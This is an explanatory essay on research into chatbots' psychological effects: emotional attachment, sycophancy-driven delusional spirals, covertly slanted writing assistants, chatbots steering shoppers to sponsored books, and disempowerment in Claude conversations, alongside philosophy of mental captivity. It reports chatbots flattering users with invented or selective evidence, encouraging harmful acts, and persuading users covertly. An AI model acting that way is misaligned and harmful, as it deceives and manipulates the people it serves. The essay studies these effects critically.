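People readily treat a program that talks as if it had a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace this back to ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot that users credited with understanding. They argue that knowing a chatbot is a machine may not stop people from doing this, because they are used to fluent language coming from other people.

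To study the effects of regular use, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

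People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so the trial doesn't show whether heavy use caused these problems or resulted from them. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month wouldn't remove this effect.

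The features that the researchers assigned at random had small and mixed effects. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, but this advantage shrank with heavier use. The voices also led people to spend more time talking, so comparing people at equal use may miss part of the voices' effect. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose their topics freely, but less dependent on the chatbot, which doesn't fit well with the idea that intimate conversation by itself causes dependence.

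In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Several of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The team found a pattern in a model's internal activity that made the model joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions of the chatbot, from cold to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

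In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. Yet people with a warm version were on average 6 points sadder when the conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They felt more understood by the chatbot than people with a cold version did, but that feeling declined faster.

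Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting, and in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues believe they saw an early form of this pattern. The warm versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

"Addiction" would be too strong a word for what they measured. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad when something harmless ends. But the results suggest that people's desire to return to a chatbot is a poor measure of how much it benefits them.

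These results also point to a risk in training on ratings. Developers mostly train on first impressions, and people's first impressions greatly overestimated how engaging they would find a warm chatbot after a month. The researchers found that models released between 2023 and 2025 had become steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was already on the warm side of their scale, and moderate warmth produced the most attachment.

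Kirk and colleagues also found that emotional conversations made people rely on the chatbot about 9 points more than political ones did, and that the gap grew over the month. This seems to conflict with the earlier trial's result for personal topics, but that trial compared personal topics with a free choice of subject, which may also include plenty of personal talk. It also measured distress and need rather than how often people took the chatbot's advice.

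### Delusional spirals

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites his case as an example of a delusional spiral, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. The paper uses a mathematical model to test whether this could happen to a perfectly rational person.

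In the model, a user starts out thinking it equally likely that vaccines are safe or dangerous. In truth they are safe. The conversation then repeats four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
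3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, updates her belief by the rules of probability.

Each report changes her odds by a factor of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones, since 1.5¹² is about 130. The chance of this happening within 100 rounds is less than 1% with an impartial chatbot, but it happened to half of the simulated users whose chatbot always flattered them. That chatbot's reports echo the user and carry no information about vaccines, so whichever opinion she voices early on tends to strengthen. Even flattery in one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly.

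Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to tell. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the chatbot can show her that one. An impartial chatbot would give her supporting evidence only 40% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of what a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot tells her will favour it. She passes that point after receiving three more misleading reports than accurate ones.

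Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and tries to work out how much. She was much less likely to spiral. She noticed when the chatbot flattered her most of the time and stopped believing it, but when it flattered her only sometimes, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Flattery that used true evidence was harder for her to detect than flattery that used invented evidence, so it fooled her more often.

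Even an ideal reasoner can be misled by a flattering chatbot, but the dramatic results come from a user who wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. If she knows that it may flatter her, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood cannot exceed 1 in 99, averaged over all the degrees of flattery she considers possible. The researchers acknowledge that some of the increases are small, but point out that even a tiny rate would affect many people if a billion used chatbots.

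The model also leaves out friends, doctors and newspapers, any of which might correct the user. It shows that flattery could be enough to cause a spiral, but it doesn't establish that flattery caused Torres's. Torres eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, as did Allan Brooks, who had come to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery. Both kept spiralling, whereas a perfectly rational user would have discounted what the chatbot told them from then on, so something besides the model's mechanism probably also contributed.

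### How many people are affected

Estimates of how often this happens are poor. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports from late 2025 that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful death lawsuits. Among the 700 million weekly users mentioned earlier, 300 cases would be fewer than one per million, but this isn't an estimate of the true rate because most cases may go uncounted.

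The count could also include people who would have become ill anyway, since among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, some will develop delusions for other reasons. To measure the effect of chatbots, researchers would have to compare rates of delusion between users and similar non-users, or see whether the rate changes when a company makes its chatbot more or less agreeable.

Estimates of emotional use are better, though they vary with the question. Among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users relied on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not companion apps. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots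 for emotional support or guidance. None of these figures measures dependence, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice after a bad day may be no worse off. In Fang and colleagues' trial, average emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Some people probably benefit from AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that companions relieve loneliness, mainly by making people feel heard. Kirk and colleagues cite other evidence of better moods and fewer suicidal thoughts. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' own finding of no benefit after four weeks, since a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without having a lasting effect. They also studied a cross-section of the public, and people who have nobody else to talk to might benefit more or become more dependent.

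Over the month of Fang and colleagues' trial, participants became slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have been due to the time of year.

### What companies gain from attachment

A company's reason to encourage attachment depends on how it makes money. An app that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, and one that charges by the message earns more when they write more. With a flat subscription, each extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue, so the company gains only if people renew. A tactic that adds a minute to a conversation is therefore most valuable to an app with advertisements, while guilt-tripping subscribers could lose a company money if it makes them want to quit.

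De Freitas and colleagues reported that in 2025 PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and that all the apps they audited except Flourish sold premium features. How an app made money did not neatly predict its behaviour. PolyBuzz and Talkie did the most to keep people from leaving, but Chai, which also carried advertisements, did less than Replika and Character.ai. Five apps are too few to draw a conclusion from.

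Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because users like it and come back for more. OpenAI's withdrawal of an update that its test users had liked shows that this incentive can be overcome, at least when the flattery is bad enough to embarrass the company. OpenAI says it looks at how much people use a new version in its small trials, but it doesn't say how much weight it gives this, or whether its staff have targets for use or retention. Such targets would be better evidence of a company's aims than its prices, because they would show whether managers reward staff for keeping people talking.

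Companies can also decide to give up the money. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes a tarot-reading chatbot that Luke Whiting and Max Ockner ran on Instagram. It was free at first, then asked users for a few dollars to continue, so the people who couldn't stop talking to it were potentially its best customers. The founders shut it down after reading the messages and finding that some users were close to homelessness or thinking of harming themselves, and a few were chatting incessantly. Their project was tiny, and a company whose investors expect growth would have more to lose by doing the same.

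## The claim that people live in prisons of their own minds

The best-known modern version of the captivity claim comes from the last chapter of Huxley's *Brave New World Revisited* (1958). Under habeas corpus, a judge can order a jailer to bring a prisoner to court and can then examine the case. Huxley argued that no such remedy could exist for minds, because a jailer can't bring a captive mind into court and the captive, who thinks he is acting on his own initiative, won't complain. Huxley wrote that "the walls of his prison are invisible" to him, and that only other people can see he isn't free.

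Huxley's captive is held by a state or a private interest that uses methods such as propaganda and brainwashing to make him think, feel and act in a particular way. Huxley wrote that some freedom was left in the world, so he didn't believe that everyone was already captive. He wanted laws to protect that freedom, including a ban on subliminal messages on television. The popular claim that we all live in prisons of our own minds leaves out both the captor and the methods, which makes it much harder to assess.

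The image goes back to Plato's *Republic*. Prisoners who have been chained in a cave since childhood watch shadows on a wall and take them for reality. One of them gets out, sees the sun and returns, but the others think the journey has ruined his eyes. Plato can call the prisoners deluded because one of them has been outside. Anyone who applies the story to real people needs some other way to check their beliefs against reality.

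People who call the mind a prison may mean that we know the world only through our own mental models, that we don't notice what influences us, that evidence can't change our beliefs, or that our wants come from outside us. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

### Knowing the world through mental models

The brain builds its picture of the world partly by guessing from incomplete signals, and visual illusions show that it can guess wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but that person knows they are equal and can act on that knowledge. People can therefore use one part of a mental model to correct another, even though they can't step outside their models.

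We know the world through a mental model, but it doesn't follow that we know only the model. That is like arguing that we can't see things as they are because we can see them only with our eyes. The philosopher David Stove once held a competition to find the worst argument in the world, and gave the prize to an argument of this kind.

Captivity also implies that the captive would be better off outside. But someone with no mental models wouldn't be freer, because they couldn't recognise a door, let alone decide to walk through it.

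People quickly discover some mistakes, such as miscounting the stairs in the dark. Other mistakes may never have consequences they notice, such as a wrong belief about monetary policy or a stranger's motives. Someone who controlled most of what a person heard about such subjects could keep a false belief in place for years. This is a real worry, but the person would be a captive because someone else controlled their information, not because they had mental models, which they would have either way.

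### Not noticing what moves us

People often explain their choices confidently but wrongly. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* traces the scientific debate to a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and notes that stage magicians have exploited this weakness for centuries. A magician can steer a spectator to a particular card, and the spectator will say they chose it freely.

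In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. In three of the rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to detect 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected at the end. Researchers call this failure choice blindness. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

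*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey that secretly reversed two of their answers, then discussed what they had supposedly written. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of the view they had stated moments before.

Choice blindness is good evidence for invisible walls only if participants really don't notice the swaps, and people can notice a swap without saying so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a computer version with 64 people, measuring their pupils and asking them afterwards to pick out the swapped pairs. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of the swaps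 they hadn't mentioned. Most of those who had never spoken up said they had taken the swaps for part of the experiment, and others had thought they must have pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils widened at the swaps whether or not they said anything, as pupils do when people are surprised.

Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them, and estimate that participants had noticed about 65% of the unreported ones. That figure comes mostly from the colour photographs. In a second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of unfamiliar faces like those in the original study, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. The computer hadn't swapped about a third of the pairs they picked out, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses. The researchers also concede that their results may not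 fully apply to experiments with card tricks. Someone who sees the experimenter hand over a photograph has good reason to doubt their own memory rather than suspect a swap.

Choice blindness is therefore probably real but weaker than the original figures suggest, and it depends on how much people care. Grassi and colleagues cite experiments in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. The moral survey is harder to dismiss, though some of its participants may also have been reluctant to accuse the experimenter of altering their answers. The fact that people invent reasons for choosing between two strangers' faces is poor evidence that they are wrong about why they married or changed jobs.

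Experiments on writing assistants avoid this problem because they compare groups instead of relying on people to complain. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed its language model, GPT-3, to favour one side. The paper estimates that people whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

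Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side, so they weren't just accepting suggestions to finish sooner. Few noticed that the assistant was slanted. Only 10% of those who agreed with it thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar effects with models newer than GPT-3 in two experiments published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the 30% or so who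 accepted no suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The second experiment tested whether telling people that the assistant was biased would reduce its influence. The researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that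 "nothing helped".

Yet warnings seem to help against chatbots that argue openly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short notice that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that such models may present only one side. The notice reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed yet, and the result for each warning in the second of its two experiments was statistically borderline. Some of the change in opinion may also have been ordinary drift between surveys, so the notice may not have reduced persuasion itself by the same percentage.

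One plausible explanation for the difference is that people can treat a chatbot they are arguing with as an opponent, while an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of their own sentence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or that the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. A warning about the assistant wouldn't necessarily prevent either effect. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also used different topics, models and warnings.

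*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how a slanted assistant can steer people who use their own judgement throughout. The writers it studied accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could accept or reject only the ideas the assistant offered. Suppose someone is weighing six considerations about the death penalty, three on each side, and the assistant keeps supplying more for one side. She may judge each one fairly and still write a lopsided essay. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect. According to Science News, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, as a precaution.

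These experiments are the best evidence for anything like Huxley's invisible walls, but the effect was small. On a scale where 3 means "not sure" and 5 means "yes", half a point is a quarter of the way from one to the other. The researchers had deliberately slanted the assistants, and they measured the shift soon after the writing task, so it may not last. People can be influenced without noticing and still be free to change their minds the next day.

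### Beliefs that evidence can't reach

People could also be captive if no evidence could change their beliefs. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear the other side, perhaps only because their friends all agree with them. In an echo chamber, they may hear the other side constantly but have learned not to trust it.

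Suppose a woman is 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1) that a sweetener is poisonous, and a toxicologist tells her it is safe.

If she is in a bubble, she hasn't heard from toxicologists before but has nothing against them. She thinks a toxicologist would say this 90% of the time if the sweetener were safe and 20% of the time if it were poisonous. Her odds fall to 4 × 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.9 to 1, so she is 47% sure it is poisonous.

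If she is in an echo chamber, people she trusts have told her that toxicologists take bribes to hide the danger. She thinks the toxicologist would call the sweetener safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 95% of the time if it were poisonous. When the toxicologist calls it safe, her odds that it is poisonous rise to 4 × 0.95 / 0.90, or about 4.2 to 1, and she becomes 81% sure. Hearing the other side has slightly strengthened her belief, and hearing more toxicologists say the same would strengthen it further. Each step of her reasoning is correct given whom she trusts.

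For some years, political scientists thought that correcting ordinary people's false beliefs often strengthened those beliefs. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in *When Corrections Fail* (2010) that some American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. They called this a backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested dozens of political issues in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) and found almost no sign of it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when those facts were awkward for their own side. Nyhan has since accepted that backfire effects are rare.

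These results refute the idea that contradicting people usually entrenches their views, but not Nguyen's argument, because a survey of the general public will include few people from a tight echo chamber, and an average may not reveal how those few responded. People can also accept a correction without changing their politics. A voter may agree that a candidate's crime figures were wrong and still vote for the candidate, which isn't irrational if the figures were never the reason for the vote.

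A short conversation with a chatbot can weaken even conspiracy theorists' beliefs, although conspiracy theories usually include reasons to distrust the authorities. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. It may still be compatible with Nguyen's account, if believers have learned to distrust journalists and officials but not yet chatbots. But a chatbot that never disagrees can make matters worse by putting its user in something like a one-person bubble, which is part of how delusional spirals arise.

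Nguyen's example of an escape is Derek Black, who grew up in a leading white nationalist family in the United States and was expected to inherit the movement. At college, a Jewish fellow student kept inviting Black to dinner. Black came to trust the people there, began to take their arguments seriously and eventually renounced the movement. More exposure to outsiders' arguments would probably have done little without the friendship. Echo chambers can therefore be hard to leave for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but people do leave them. Huxley himself observed that strict religious schooling had often produced free-thinkers and revolutionaries. He blamed inefficient methods and expected a scientific dictatorship to do better.

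### Wants that someone or something else made

A person might reason well and still be captive if their wants weren't really their own. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster explored one way this can happen. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished them from deliberate changes, as when someone who can't afford to travel sets out to enjoy walking near home.

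Huxley similarly wrote that a dodo that can feed itself without flying soon gives up flight, and that many well-fed people would give up freedom in the same way. But he added that the grounded dodos would clamour for their wings as soon as the rations fell. This resembles one of Elster's tests for an adaptive preference, which is that it tends to reverse when the available options change. If someone lowers the branch, the fox should start to like grapes again, unless he has tasted them and found them sour.

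Elster also suggested a test for ruling out such preferences. If someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives can't have produced the want. The test is useful but limited, because an advertiser can create a want in someone who has plenty of alternatives. Adapting to what is possible also isn't always a loss. A man of forty who no longer wants to be a professional footballer is probably happier for it.

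Since everyone's wants come from somewhere, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought their origin mattered less than how people feel about having them. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he contrasted two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wishes it wouldn't move him to act, while the other is happy to have it. On Frankfurt's account, only the first acts against his own will. Someone who sets a limit on her phone use and then overrides it every night is, in a small way, like the unwilling addict. But she isn't captive to a love of music that she got from her parents and is glad to have.

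The difficulty is that a thorough manipulator could produce the gladness too. Huxley expected a scientific dictatorship to raise most people to love their servitude. Frankfurt accepted that, on his view, people who fully identify with a want are responsible for acting on it, even if a manipulator gave it to them.

Derk Pereboom built an argument on this difficulty in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In each case, Plum endorses the desire he acts on and can respond to reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning directly, moment by moment. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing made him that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier physical causes determine everything people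 do. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not to blame in the first case, and finds no difference between each case and the next that could make him blameworthy. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't to blame in the fourth case either, and that nobody would be to blame for anything in such a world.

Michael McKenna replies by starting from the fourth case, where it is at least an open question whether the ordinary man is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, then the question is also open in the first case, and the neuroscientists' involvement only makes it seem settled.

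Other philosophers look for a difference between the cases. One possible difference is that in the early cases other people intend the result. Pereboom answers that Plum would seem just as blameless if a machine that had come into existence by chance controlled his brain. Another possible difference is in the person's history. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people become responsible partly by coming, over time, to treat the way they make decisions as their own. This excuses someone whose brain the neuroscientists took over yesterday, but it is less clear whether it excuses someone they programmed from birth.

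None of this settles the debate about blame. But even if Pereboom is right, it doesn't follow that everyone is a captive, because he doesn't deny that people can deliberate, learn and change their minds. The cases also differ in a way that matters more for captivity than for blame. If Plum has second thoughts in the first case, the neuroscientists can notice and steer him back, which his genes and childhood can't do. Daniel Dennett argued similarly in *Elbow Room* (1984) that the past causes what people do but doesn't control them, since a controller must be able to respond to what they do.

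A ranking system or a chatbot reacts to what the user does, which makes it more like Pereboom's neuroscientists than a strict childhood is. It is therefore a possible controller, but how much control it has depends on how well it works. The measured effects of feeds and chatbots are far weaker than the power Pereboom gives his neuroscientists.

### Why the general claim can't lose

Someone who believes that all minds are imprisoned has an answer to every objection. If people say they feel free, the believer replies that captives would say the same. This is a fair point, because if captives and free people are equally likely to feel free, the feeling is no evidence either way.

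But the same reasoning works against the believer. Failing to find the walls can't show that they are well hidden. Suppose someone gives the walls a probability p, and would have a chance d of finding them if they existed. If she searches and finds nothing, the probability should change to

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

This is never higher than p. It equals p only if she was already certain or if d is zero, meaning the search had no chance of finding anything. So a failed search is either evidence against the walls or no evidence at all.

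Failing to notice manipulation can be very weak evidence that there is none, as the results from Jakesch and colleagues show. Suppose a woman thinks her writing assistant is equally likely to be slanted or balanced, and that she would never see a slant in a balanced one. She uses it and notices nothing odd. If it shares her opinions, she had about a 10% chance of noticing a slant, so the probability that it is slanted falls only from 50% to 47%. If it opposes her opinions, she had about a 30% chance of noticing, and the probability falls to 41%. She would be wrong to conclude that nothing is steering her, or to take her failure to notice as a sign that something is.

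Someone who believes that all minds are prisons can protect the claim by insisting that nobody could ever detect the prison. The claim is then compatible with anything that might happen, and it gives nobody a reason to do anything differently. The believer would also have to explain how they found out, since their own mind would be a prison too, and the idea that all minds are prisons might be part of what confines them.

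Huxley's version avoids this problem because he said that the captive can't see his own servitude but other people can, so someone can check. A control group does this better than an individual observer could. Nobody in the writing experiments could tell how much the assistant had changed their opinion, but comparing them with people who had written alone revealed the average change. The comparison can only measure an influence that the control group wasn't exposed to. If both groups watch television, it can measure the effect of a slanted assistant but not the effect of television.

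### Three tests and a worked case

Testing the claim that people live in prisons of their own minds requires a particular belief or want, a suspected cause, and the people it affects. Three further questions are useful: whether the belief responds to evidence, whether the person would still endorse it after learning its cause, and whether they could give it up.

If a belief responds to evidence, some observation could weaken it. The woman in the echo chamber became slightly surer that the sweetener was poisonous when a toxicologist called it safe. By her own assumptions, if the toxicologist refuses to call it safe, her odds that it is poisonous should fall to 4 × 0.05 / 0.10, or 2 to 1, which is 67%. If she counts the refusal as proof of poison too, she has stopped responding to evidence.

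The test of endorsement needs a clear comparison. In the experiment reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers saw them as more opinionated and more competent when they used AI, among other changes. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them, so they endorsed the text as a whole but not everything the AI had done to it. Keeping an opinion after learning its cause is also ambiguous. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, the people who heard about the assistant's bias afterwards may have reconsidered the arguments and found them good, or they may have been unable to stop the arguments from influencing them.

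People can leave only if they have somewhere to go and can bear the consequences of leaving. The students who would pay for everyone to quit a social media platform, but wouldn't quit alone, are free to leave only in a limited sense. Whether people can leave is also not a sufficient test, because Huxley's captive could leave at any time but doesn't want to.

A shopping experiment allows all three tests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five leading chatbots, which either listed sponsored books first or tried to persuade people to choose them. Afterwards, participants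 could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the same choice again.

| How the participant chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book, after the truth (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
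| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

The accuracy column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias is counted as zero. Only 22% of the group with the persuasive chatbot and no warning reported any bias.

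At least 34 in every 100 people chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion, based on a comparison with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. When the persuasive chatbot had to hide what it was doing, the share choosing sponsored books fell from 61% to 41%. Hiding the influence weakened it in this experiment, whereas Huxley assumed that the most effective control would also be the hardest to see.

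The result of the first test is unclear. The labels and warning reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by less than 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People who knew that the chatbot was selling something had a reason to distrust its praise, but most apparently didn't distrust it enough to choose another book. However, the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others, and a label was no evidence that a book was bad. A better test would have given people a damning review of the book and checked whether they still wanted it.

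The second test gives a mixed result. Across the groups, between 30% and 39% of people initially kept their book and the rest took the dollar. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, learning the truth reduced the share of keepers by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one keeper in seven changed their mind. If everyone who changed their mind had picked a sponsored book, the proportion among keepers of sponsored books would be nearer one in four. Salvi and colleagues conclude that participants largely stood by their choices, but this is too generous, because the alternative was a dollar, not the book they would otherwise have picked. Someone can prefer a thriller to a dollar and still wish the chatbot had shown them a better thriller. Most people had also taken the dollar before they learned the truth, so they can't have cared much about the book.

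Participants could easily leave. They could take the money, and outside the experiment they could buy books elsewhere without losing touch with their friends. The chatbot steered many people without their noticing, and at least some objected when they found out, but it didn't hold them captive. It would come closer to doing so if it also chose most of what they read and bought, because they would then have little else to compare its advice with.

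## When influence becomes a loss of agency

A person loses agency if they come to have a distorted picture of their situation, replace their own values with the system's, let the system decide or act for them, or can no longer make any difference through their choices. Someone who changes their mind about the minimum wage after talking to a chatbot has lost no agency if the chatbot's reasons were true and they remain free to reconsider.

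Researchers have begun to examine people's conversations with chatbots for distorted beliefs, values adopted from the chatbot, and decisions left to it. The fear that human choices will stop making a difference concerns whole societies, and is still supported mostly by argument rather than empirical evidence.

### Disempowerment in a single conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the nature they care about. Or the person might be short of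 time and let the chatbot write their public comment, which then misrepresents their position.

Changing behaviour, deferring to someone else or losing a skill isn't enough to meet this definition. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered for switching from navigating by the stars to using GPS. By the same standard, the Google Maps users Harari worries about have lost a skill, but not their agency, as long as they can still get where they want to go.

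The definition covers a single situation, but agency is a lasting capacity. The person who let a chatbot write their comment about the forest can still write the next one themselves. However, Sharma and colleagues argue that such episodes can compound, because people who act on false beliefs or values that aren't their own may end up in circumstances that don't suit them, perhaps without realising it.

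### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The researchers applied this definition to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. A conversation rarely shows a user's values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compared this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it.

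To protect users' privacy, software rather than people read the conversations. A small Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest. The table shows what each grade meant, with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Lets a small factual error pass (1 in 60) | Validates questionable beliefs (1 in 245) | Confirms delusions or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
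| Value judgement | User sometimes asks its opinion on values (1 in 70) | User regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong (1 in 210) | User systematically hands over moral judgement (1 in 2,100) |
| Action | User asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) | User regularly hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) | User hands over many decisions in different parts of life (1 in 6,000) |

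Severe reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The number of new victims each day could be lower, because one person can have many of these conversations. The rate could also differ for other chatbots, whose users may behave differently from Claude's.

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The rate was less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

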